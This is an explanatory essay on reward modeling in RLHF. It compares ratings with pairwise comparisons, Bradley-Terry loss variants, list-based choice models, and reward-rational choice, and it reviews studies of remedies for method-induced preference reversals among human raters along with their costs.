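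Some developers ask raters how much better the preferred answer is, and put the reply into the error. If Δ is the lead of the chosen answer and m is the reported strength, from 1 to 3, two ways of doing this are

$$\text{margin: } -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta - m)}} \qquad\qquad \text{scaled: } -m \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

When the chosen answer leads by 1 point and the rater called it much better, the ordinary error is 0.31, the margin error is 2.13 and the scaled error is 0.94. The margin version requires a larger lead for a stronger preference, while the scaled version has the same effect as including the pair three times. Meta used a margin for its Llama 2 models but, according to Lambert, removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response time as a signal of preference strength, so raters don't have to report it.

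Comparisons have an advantage over ratings when raters use the scale differently. Suppose a strict rater would give answer A a 3 and answer B a 2, and a lenient one would give A a 5 and B a 4. Both prefer A, but if the strict rater sees only A and the lenient one only B, regression on their ratings puts B ahead. A developer can reduce this problem by standardizing each rater's ratings (subtracting her average and dividing by her standard deviation), provided that everyone saw a similar mix of answers. In a comparison, a rater's strictness applies to both answers and cancels out. Her taste still affects the scores, for example if she always picks the longer answer, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of such annotator effects among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model.

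### An illustration with two attributes

All of this can happen while the raters' preferences stay the same, but the method can also affect those preferences. Suppose people judge two answers on accuracy and detail, and give accuracy a weight of 0.7 when comparing the answers and 0.5 when rating them one at a time. The numbers are invented, but if accuracy is the more important attribute, the prominence effect is a reason to expect it to get more weight in comparisons.

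| | Accuracy | Detail | Value in comparison (0.7 and 0.3) | Value in rating (0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Answer B | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

If the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.9 means that 71% of raters choose A, and the reward model learns to score A higher. A model trained on the ratings learns to score B half a point higher. Changing the training formula wouldn't remove this disagreement, because it comes from the question the raters answered. Lambert says that developers who have scores most often reduce them to a preferred and a rejected answer before training. Here, that would make B the preferred answer, so Bradley-Terry training on the ratings would also score B higher.

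Collecting more ratings wouldn't help either. Suppose the developer has only ratings but wants the gap people show in comparisons, where A leads by 0.9. The ratings put A behind by 0.5 on average, so the method shifts the gap by 1.4 points. If individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected squared error in the estimated gap, with n ratings of each answer, is

$$1.4^2 + \frac{2 \times 1.5^2}{n} = 1.96 + \frac{4.5}{n}$$

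With 20 ratings of each answer, this is about 2.19. With 2,000 it is 1.96, and it can't go any lower. The extra data removes the random error, which was already small. It also makes it much harder to get the intended order by luck, since A would come out ahead about 15% of the time with 20 ratings and practically never with 2,000.

Selection can make the difference larger. Imagine a language model whose answers vary in accuracy and detail, independently and by the same amount, with both attributes following a normal distribution. A developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows how far the kept answer is above the average, in standard deviations:

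| Answers to choose from | Scored with comparison weights | Scored with rating weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No gain | No gain |
| 4 | Accuracy +0.95, detail +0.41 | Accuracy +0.73, detail +0.73 |
| 64 | Accuracy +2.15, detail +0.92 | Accuracy +1.66, detail +1.66 |

The difference in detail between the two selected answers grows from about 0.3 standard deviations with four candidates to 0.7 with 64. It grows more if detailed answers tend to contain more mistakes. With a correlation of −0.5 between accuracy and detail, choosing from 64 answers with the rating weights raises both by about 1.2 standard deviations. The comparison weights raise accuracy by 2.1 but leave detail slightly below average, so two mildly different reward models produce noticeably different chatbots. The models will still pick the same answer if one candidate is both the most accurate and the most detailed.

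Reinforcement learning can go further than selection because it changes which answers the language model produces. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for the real objective and warns that training can optimize it too far. In Bansal's results, each reward model did better when the judges used the method it was trained on, which suggests that the method of asking is one source of the gap between the reward and the real objective.

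### Tests of ratings against comparisons

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler compared the two kinds of training on machine translations from German into English. Sixteen students rated 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with the option of stating no preference. The researchers showed some items twice to check whether people repeated their answers.

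Raters agreed with one another about equally in both tasks (0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Standardizing each person's ratings raised agreement to 0.28. People seemed more consistent with their own earlier answers when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but with so few raters this difference could be due to chance.

Kreutzer and colleagues found that a reward model trained on ratings did better than one trained on comparisons. They checked each model's scores for new translations against the number of edits each translation needed to match a human one. The rank correlation between higher scores and fewer edits was 0.22 for the rating-trained model and 0.13 for the comparison-trained one. They then used each model to train a translation system. The system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations,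 rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the rating-trained model and to 27.8 with the comparison-trained one.

The paper links this advantage to the reliability of standardized ratings, but most of it may come from the training formula, or from the fact that a rating contains more information than a choice. When the researchers simulated both kinds of feedback from a single automatic measure of quality, the correlations were 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons, and the BLEU scores were 28.2 and 27.8. The advantage of ratings was at least as large as with human feedback, even though there were no human preferences for the method to change. The control is imperfect, because the simulated comparisons were less informative than preferences from several people would be. But reliability alone doesn't seem to have helped much. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised agreement in the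 standardized ratings from 0.28 to 0.51, but the translation system did not improve.

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, ran a similar test on chatbot answers. Raters saw a prompt with two answers, scored each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained each reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, where the reward model has to score the better answer higher.

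| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin error | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with scaled error | 92.7 |

With the scaled error, comparisons did about as well as ratings. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format of the data and the training method don't matter much, as long as training uses all the information in the raters' answers. That is a reasonable reading of the scores, but they don't show whether the models reward different kinds of answers. Two models that each get 93% of pairs right could still disagree on up to 14% of them.

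The way Nvidia's raters worked also made a large method effect unlikely. Each rater saw both answers while scoring them and compared them straight afterwards. Hsee's explanation of preference reversals depends on people sometimes seeing an option alone, which never happened here, and a rater who had just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 had an obvious reason to prefer the first. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. So the study is a good test of the two training formulas, but a weak test of whether separate ratings and comparisons would produce the same reward model.

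A five-point scale misses some preferences between answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still had a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. This may be why Wang and colleagues got disappointing results in early experiments when they converted ratings into preferences for Bradley-Terry training.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the formulas on the same Nvidia answers, with both kinds of label, and got a different result. It trained reward models from a range of language models, and regression beat Bradley-Terry by a large margin. The Bradley-Terry models were trained without the pairs that Nvidia had dropped as too close to call, and they apparently used only the direction of each preference. Nvidia's own model had also scored 1.5 points lower than regression when trained on direction alone. The choice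 of language model may matter too, since Nvidia's result came from a single large one.

The choice of label matters when people order answers differently by rating them than by comparing them. A model can then predict their ratings perfectly and still get their comparisons wrong, as it would with A and B in the two-attribute example. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error on individual scores also lowers an upper limit on the error in predicted preferences, but the proof assumes that one true score underlies both, so it doesn't cover this case.

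### How a longer list of answers can reverse the scores

Raters don't have to see answers in pairs. They can pick a favorite from a longer list, and developers can extend the Bradley-Terry formula to cover this. The probability that a rater picks answer y from a list Y is then

$$P(y \mid Y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{z \in Y} e^{r(z)}}$$

This formula assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that how often people choose one answer relative to another doesn't depend on what else is on the list. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, show why this is a bad assumption for text. Suppose half of people prefer dogs as pets and half prefer cats. They split evenly when offered "dog" and "cat". If we add "feline" to the list, half should still choose "dog", while the cat lovers divide between the other two words. But if all three words have equal scores, the formula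 gives each a third of the choices.

Xu and colleagues give an example in which this reverses the order. Sixty percent of people prefer one type of answer and 40% prefer another. If a list contains two answers of the popular type and one of the other, the 60% split their votes evenly, so the three answers get 30%, 30% and 40%. To reproduce these shares, the formula has to score the less popular type higher by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29 points. With one answer of each type, it would correctly score the popular type higher by about 0.41 points.

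They tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4 gave more background. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. They trained one reward model on 800 pairs, each with one answer from each model, and another on 800 lists, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated raters picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both cases. On new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs agreed with the raters about 70% of the time, but the one trained on lists agreed less than half the time and tended to favor GPT-3.5's answers.

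The reason is that GPT-4 supplied 75% of the answers on each list but won only 70% of the choices. Each of its answers therefore won about 23% of the choices, compared with 30% for the one from GPT-3.5. In the simplified setting that Xu and colleagues analyze, training goes wrong whenever the popular type makes up a larger share of mixed lists than of people's choices. If a language model already produces the popular type 80% of the time, that type will make up 66% of mixed lists of four on average, but only 60% of people like it. Training can therefore stop a model from producing what most people want, even if the model was already good at it. The same problem affects direct preference optimization, which applies this formula directly to the language model without a separate reward model.

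The experiment used simulated raters and only one prompt, though Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results. It also tested lists, which are a less common format than pairs. It is relevant here because the raters have the same preferences with a list as with a pair, so the reversal comes entirely from the formula. Asking the raters again or screening out inconsistent ones wouldn't reveal the problem.

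Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could break longer lists into pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. One flaw appears in their three-answer example if we know only each person's favorite. The less popular answer then beats a given popular one in 40% of lists and loses to it in 30%, so it still looks better. We can't compare the two in the remaining 30%, because those people chose the other popular answer. A full ranking avoids this, because the 60% would put both popular answers above the less popular one. OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine answers for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and trained on every pair in them.

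### One formula for several kinds of feedback

If each form of feedback needs its own interpretation, a developer might prefer a general model of how people give feedback. Jeon and colleagues proposed one in 2020, called reward-rational choice. It treats whatever a person does as a choice from the set of things she could have done. If C is that set, and ψ(c) is the output that response c stands for, then the probability that she gives response c is

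$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. (If a response stands for several possible outputs, we use their average reward.) In a pairwise comparison, C contains just A and B, and we get the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap multiplied by β. If the person can also declare a tie, we can treat that as asking for either answer at random. If she can edit an answer, C contains every version she could have written, and leaving the answer alone is evidence that none of the alternatives was much better.

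Ratings are harder to fit into reward-rational choice, because a score of 5 isn't an output, and someone who chose the score with the highest reward would always give a 7. The developer has to assume what each score stands for. For example, a thumbs-up could mean that the person would choose this answer over the one she had expected. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses reward-rational choice for comparisons and corrections but ordinary regression for ratings.

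The framework handles differences in noise well. If people are careful in one task and careless in another, each task can have its own β. When the better answer's reward is 1 point higher, people choose it 88% of the time if β is 2 and 62% of the time if β is 0.5. This kind of difference makes choices and valuations of gambles disagree even when preferences are stable, and a developer who modeled it wouldn't mistake it for a change of preference. The framework also accounts for the alternatives, so a win over a poor answer counts for less than a win over a good one.

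But the framework has only one reward function r for every kind of feedback. In the two-attribute example, the comparisons require r(A) to be greater than r(B), and the ratings require the opposite. No positive value of β can reverse a ranking, so the framework can't represent a preference that depends on the method, for the same reason that a single utility function can't represent a preference reversal. It also can't represent Hsee's effect, because the reward of an answer doesn't depend on what appears next to it. The framework has no term for which answer came first. Its formula is the same as the one for lists, so it makes the same mistake about near-duplicates.

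A developer could still fit the model to conflicting data. Suppose the fitted gap between A and B is an average of the gaps in the two kinds of feedback, weighted by the number of judgements of each kind. With equal numbers of ratings and comparisons, A leads by 0.2. With twice as many ratings as comparisons, B leads by 0.03. So which answer ranks higher would depend on how the developer divided the budget. The conflict might also lower the fitted β, which would make the raters look more careless than they are.

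Metz and colleagues simulated all their feedback, so their experiments can't show how serious this is. They derived six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, from known reward functions for simulated robots and vehicles. When they added errors, they mostly did so by disturbing the underlying reward. Several kinds of feedback produced competitive results, but every kind reflected the same preferences by design. They note that real feedback may contain biases and call for studies with people.

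A developer can represent a changed preference by letting the weights depend on the method of asking, as contingent weighting does for gambles. In the two-attribute example, accuracy would then have one weight for comparisons and another for ratings. To estimate both weights, the developer needs judgements made by both methods on similar answers, ideally from the same people. The language model still has to train on one score per answer, so the developer must choose which weights to use.

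## What reduces method effects, and at what cost

A developer whose raters score one answer higher but pick the other in a comparison can try changing the raters, the question, the data or the reward model. Which change helps depends on the cause of the disagreement. Having raters take more care or averaging more of their judgments reduces noise, but may not reduce a bias that comes from the method, because careful raters can have it too. Almost all the evidence on remedies comes from studies of gambles and simple computer tasks, so we can only guess how well most remedies would work on chatbot answers.

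The same remedy can reduce noise much more than bias, as in an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden that Braga describes. They had 93 people choose between a likely bet and a long shot and also put a value on each. Of those who chose the likely bet, 60% valued the long shot higher, which is the standard reversal. Of those who chose the long shot, 33% valued the likely bet higher. Some valuations made no sense, such as a value at or above the most a bet could pay. Excluding the people who gave them lowered the two rates to 53% and 15%. The standard reversal thus became only slightly less common, while the opposite one fell by more than half, which suggests that the exclusion removed mostly noise.

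### Money, practice and second thoughts

Grether and Plott found that real money didn't remove preference reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel thought people might be bored because the two bets in each pair had nearly the same average payoff, so they also tried pairs with larger differences. Reversals became less common, but not significantly.

Practice has worked slightly better. In the Swiss experiment, a second round of the same tasks made little difference. But Braga also describes a 1971 study by Lindman in which people did the tasks six times, and by the last round their prices were more consistent with their choices. Lindman didn't report how often people reversed their preferences, so we don't know how large the improvement was.

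Either remedy would be harder to use with people who judge chatbot answers. Someone who plays a gamble sees whether she wins, but a rater who prefers the worse of two answers usually never finds out. A developer could pay raters a bonus for agreeing with each other, but that would reward them for guessing what other raters prefer instead of reporting their own preference.

People might also correct themselves if they could see their conflicting answers together. Harbaugh and colleagues tested this in their study of the fourfold pattern. They gave 96 students six gambles, each with a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of winning or losing $20. In the pricing task, students stated the most they would pay to play a gamble, or to avoid it if it involved a loss. Students could revise their six answers after each task, and at the end they laid out all twelve and could revise them again.

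Only 19 of the 96 changed nothing. The table shows how often the 32 students who priced the gambles first had the attitudes to risk that prospect theory predicts, before and after all their revisions:

| Gamble | Predicted attitude | When pricing | When choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning | Seeks risk | 47%, then 50% | 50%, then 56% |
| 80% chance of winning | Avoids risk | 88%, then 75% | 41%, then 41% |
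| 10% chance of losing | Avoids risk | 69%, then 63% | 44%, then 41% |
| 80% chance of losing | Seeks risk | 81%, then 72% | 28%, then 31% |

For the two gambles with an 80% chance, revising closed about a quarter of the gap between the methods, even though students had both sets of answers in front of them. They may have seen no conflict, since few people would notice that paying $12 for an 80% chance of $20 doesn't fit with choosing that gamble over a sure $16. The choices as a whole also looked much like coin flips, so many students may have had no firm preference to guide a correction. Stalmeier and colleagues explicitly pointed out a contradiction to seven women, but this didn't remove it either.

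Revision can also make a method effect harder to see. A rater who sees her scores while comparing two answers can pick the one she scored higher. Her scores and her choice will then agree, but we won't know what she would have chosen without seeing the scores.

### Teaching raters the rule that the formula assumes

A developer can also try to make people answer in the way the training formula assumes, instead of making their answers more consistent. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do this with people who judged short paths of a delivery van on a grid. The van loses a point for each move, gains a point for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values first, so the researchers knew which reward function the judgements should reveal.

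The usual formula assumes that people compare the points each path has earned so far, known as its partial return. But people may care more about how good the van's decisions were. Regret measures how far a path has lowered the best final score the van could still reach:

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \left[\text{points so far} + V(\text{end})\right]$$

where V is the most the van can still earn from a given position. Suppose the destination is seven moves away, so the best possible score is 43. One path makes a detour for two coins and ends eight moves from the destination, while the other heads straight there and ends four moves away.

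| Path | Points so far | Best final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | −1 | 41 | 2 |
| Straight | −3 | 43 | 0 |

The logistic formula predicts that 88% of people will prefer the detour if they compare points so far, and that 88% will prefer the straight path if they compare regret. A developer who assumes the wrong rule will learn the wrong values from people's choices.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other. In the first, people saw each path's points or its regret but weren't told to use the number. This needs the true reward function, which a developer doesn't have, so it only tested whether people can be influenced at all. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on 18 pairs of paths, with feedback on the last 12. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you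 prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well the target rule predicted each group's answers. They also learned reward functions from the answers and checked how often those functions led the van to behave almost optimally.

| Remedy | Target rule | People per group | Answers fit the rule better than the control group's? | Better learned reward? |
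|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39 (control 42) | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 (control 42) | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 | No difference | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

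The last column is less certain than the one before it, because the researchers judged it from graphs without a statistical test. The tests of fit also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they compare hundreds of individual judgements from only nine or ten people. A few unusual people could account for much of a difference.

Training seems to work better than rewording, but the trained groups also got a different question. People trained on partial return were asked which path had "the highest score so far". Part of the effect attributed to training may therefore come from asking people for a fact instead of a preference.

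In the new task, people who had learned their rule with the van judged a spaceship's paths, using different point values. Those who had learned regret didn't follow it more closely than the control group. Of the researchers' two explanations, I think the more likely is that untrained people already judged paths largely by regret, which left little to improve. The researchers also suspect fatigue, since the regret group found it harder to focus than the partial-return group did. But the regret group's average rating was 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant "very difficult", so they can't have been struggling much.

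### Whether this only teaches people to imitate the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that for both partial return and regret, the group taught the rule gave the answers that fit it best. They argue that if training had worked only by teaching people the point values more thoroughly, the group with the best understanding would have fit both rules best. Everyone whose answers they used had also passed a test on the task. They accept that some extra learning may have contributed, but expect its effect to be small.

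The objection that people were just doing what they were told is harder to answer. People told to pick the path with more points so far will give answers that fit a formula based on points so far, whether or not they think those paths are better. The researchers respond that they want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. Someone who adds up the points on a path still has to decide how much a coin is worth, and the learning algorithm can infer that from her choices. They add that a developer might reasonably want people to follow a rule they wouldn't follow naturally, if the rule makes learning easier or reduces the number of judgements needed.

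The experiment can't fully test this reply, because the researchers also taught people what a coin was worth, so people had no values of their own for the training to distort. But people trained on regret agreed with their rule more than people trained on partial return agreed with theirs. Their average ratings were 6.3 and 4.2, respectively, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).

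The partial-return group's results also show that a better fit doesn't always produce a better reward function. If every path has three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for each move raises every total by 6, so people who compare totals give the same answers. But a van that gains a point for each move instead of losing one has no reason to reach its destination. Pairs in which one path ends early can reveal the difference. The researchers included 72 such pairs out of 500, but they still attribute the poor result to this problem.

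Chatbot answers have no official point values to check judgements against. A developer who trains raters to follow a checklist will probably get more consistent judgements and a reward model that predicts them better. Both would happen even if the checklist left out something users care about. To find out whether it did, the developer would need people who had never seen the checklist to judge the resulting chatbot, preferably while reading its answers as users normally do.

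For single answers, partial return and regret largely make the same predictions, so the choice between them matters little in most language-model training today. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more in longer interactions. For example, a chatbot that asks a clarifying question may have made the best decision even though it has given the user nothing yet. The participants in their study did not judge language-model outputs.

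### Changing the question

Rewording a question costs almost nothing, but its effect is hard to predict. In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would pay more attention to where the van ended up. The answers moved significantly towards judging the quality of the decision, but did not move significantly towards the rule the researchers intended. The question about better decision-making had no significant effect on fit in this task either. The researchers had chosen the wording by vote, and most developers probably choose theirs the same way, but testing it on a few raters first would be safer.

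Changing the layout can also reduce method effects. In experiments that Braga reviews, Starmer and Sugden found fewer circular choices when each gamble appeared as a separate strip than when a table lined up the gambles' payoffs for each number drawn. The table made payoffs easier to compare, which apparently made inconsistent choices more common. The strips weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Asking for values as probabilities can exchange one bias for another.

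Describing what typical answers contain might help raters who see only one answer. Giving the normal range of distortion helped people who saw only one of Hsee's CD changers, but nobody has shown that this works for AI outputs. If a rater tends to favor the second of two answers, randomizing their order makes that tendency help each answer equally often. The tendency remains, but it now adds noise rather than bias, and more judgements can reduce the noise.

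### Measuring the gap between two methods

A developer can measure a method effect and correct for it instead of trying to prevent it. Harbaugh and colleagues provide a useful model. They gave the same people both tasks, varied which came first, and didn't mention the second task until people had finished the first. They could then compare first answers between groups and compare each person's answers across the two tasks.

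None of the studies of AI outputs described so far combines everything the design needs, so the numbers below are illustrative. A developer recruits 30 people who resemble the chatbot's users and selects 100 prompts with two answers each. Many of the pairs should involve a tradeoff, such as one answer that is more accurate and another that is more detailed. Half the raters first score the answers one at a time, with the two answers to a prompt far apart in the sequence, and compare them a few days later. The other half compare first. Everyone does each task twice, again a few days apart.

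The repeats show how much disagreement to expect from noise. For a given rater and pair, let p be the chance that she favors A when comparing and q the chance that her ratings favor A, with a coin flip to settle ties. If her errors on different occasions are independent, then

$$\underbrace{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}_{\text{methods disagree}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\Big[\underbrace{2p(1-p)}_{\text{comparisons disagree}} + \underbrace{2q(1-q)}_{\text{ratings disagree}}\Big] = (p-q)^2$$

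So the disagreement between the methods, minus the average disagreement within them, shows how far apart p and q are. Suppose someone favors A in 80% of comparisons (p). Her ratings favor A 60% of the time (q) if they are merely noisier, and 40% of the time if the method has changed her preference. In both cases, she contradicts herself in 32% of repeated comparisons and 48% of repeated ratings, an average of 40%. The methods disagree 44% of the time in the first case, which is 4 points above that average, and 56% of the time in the second, which is 16 points above it.

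A small excess could therefore still come from one method being noisier than the other. To identify a bias, the developer also has to specify which qualities the methods might favor. With gambles, we know which bet is the long shot, but "A" and "B" are arbitrary labels, and any bias towards detail will cancel out if the more detailed answer is A half the time. So other people first score every answer for accuracy and detail. The developer then estimates how strongly differences in each score affect the comparisons and, separately, the gaps between ratings.

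The ratio of the two weights helps distinguish noise from a difference in what people value. In the earlier two-attribute example, comparisons gave a weight of 0.7 to accuracy and 0.3 to detail, while ratings gave 0.5 to each. Extra noise in the comparisons would shrink both weights in roughly the same proportion, say to 0.35 and 0.15, so accuracy would still have about 2.3 times the weight of detail. A ratio of 1 in the ratings would then suggest that people value the attributes differently under each method.

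If users mostly read one answer at a time, the developer may decide to correct the comparisons towards the ratings. In the same example, A leads B by 0.9 under the comparison weights, and is 3 points more accurate and 4 points less detailed. Changing the weights shifts A's lead by

$$(0.5 - 0.7)\times 3 + (0.5 - 0.3)\times(-4) = -1.4$$

which puts B ahead by 0.5, as in the ratings. This corrects only for attributes that the developer thought to measure. He should also test it on kinds of prompts that he left out of the estimate, because with gambles even the direction of the bias changed from one kind of bet to another.

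A rater who has seen both answers together knows what each leaves out, and she may remember this when she later scores one by itself. If the gap between methods is much larger in people's first sessions than in their later ones, the earlier task has affected the later one, and the first sessions are a better measure of the gap.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

A developer who has several kinds of feedback can train a reward model on each and average their scores. Metz and colleagues did this with their six kinds of simulated feedback. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, averaging worked as well as the best single kind and clearly better than a typical one. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, it was no better than a typical single kind and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to reward models whose scores were less uncertain didn't fix this.

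In preliminary experiments on an earlier version of HalfCheetah, combining any two feedback types other than corrections worked better than using either alone. Corrections were the weakest type there, and combinations of three types also did better without them. Averaging reward models helps when they make different mistakes, but one poor model can make the average worse.

Because the simulation contained no method effect, these results can't show whether averaging would remove one. If ratings and comparisons conflicted, averaging would only produce a compromise between them. When judging any remedy, a developer should check the behavior a reward model produces as well as its accuracy. On Humanoid, another robot, some reward models matched the true reward poorly but still trained the robot almost as well as an expert, while on Ant they matched it closely but the robot did badly.

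Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, studied which kind of feedback gives the most information for a given number of questions. With five questions, demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions most, because one demonstration implies that the person preferred it to many alternatives, while a comparison rules out only the reward functions that put its two options in the wrong order. With unlimited questions, comparisons narrowed them down most, because they can cover pairs of options that no good demonstration would include. But the analysis counts questions rather than time, and writing an ideal chatbot answer takes much longer than picking one of two. It also assumes that all feedback reflects one reward function, so it can't show which kind is least biased.

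### Comparing the costs

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to pay $15 an hour. That came to $7.50 a person in the training experiment and $3.75 in the experiment that changed only the question, because people took about half as long without the training. They discarded 19 of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the other for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention. If everyone was paid, each usable participant cost about $12 with training and $8 without.

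The two-method design requires four times as much reading as an ordinary comparison. For each pair, a rater reads both answers twice separately and twice together, which makes eight readings instead of two. At a minute per reading and $15 an hour, 100 pairs would cost $200 per rater, or $6,000 for 30 raters, compared with $1,500 for comparing each pair once. The developer would also have to pay for the accuracy and detail scores. But the developer needs to use both methods only for a sample, and can collect the rest of the data by one method.

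| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | Main cost | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives, practice, revision | Noise | More time per judgement | Gambles |
| Removing inconsistent raters | Noise, but possibly also minority views | Lost data | Gambles and ratings of harmful requests |
| Training raters | Departures from a chosen rule | About twice the time per rater | Simple control tasks |
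| Rewording the question | Bias, unpredictably | A pilot study | Simple control tasks |
| Measuring the gap between methods | Bias, if the correction carries over | Four times the reading, on a sample | Gambles; untested on AI outputs |
| Averaging reward models | Noise | Several kinds of data | Simulated control tasks |

Measuring a method's bias is worthwhile only if the bias is large enough. In the earlier example, the rating method shifted the gap between two answers by 1.4 points. With 20 ratings of each answer, the expected squared error was 1.96 + 4.5/20, or about 2.19. Suppose the developer spends half the budget on measuring the shift and estimates it with a standard error of 0.3. After correction, the remaining 10 ratings of each answer give an error of 0.09 + 4.5/10 = 0.54, a reduction of three quarters. But if the method had caused no shift, the 20 uncorrected ratings would have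 had an error of only 0.23, and the study would have more than doubled it. It therefore makes sense to start with a few raters and repeated questions, and to pay for the full study only if answers differ clearly more between methods than between repeats of the same method.
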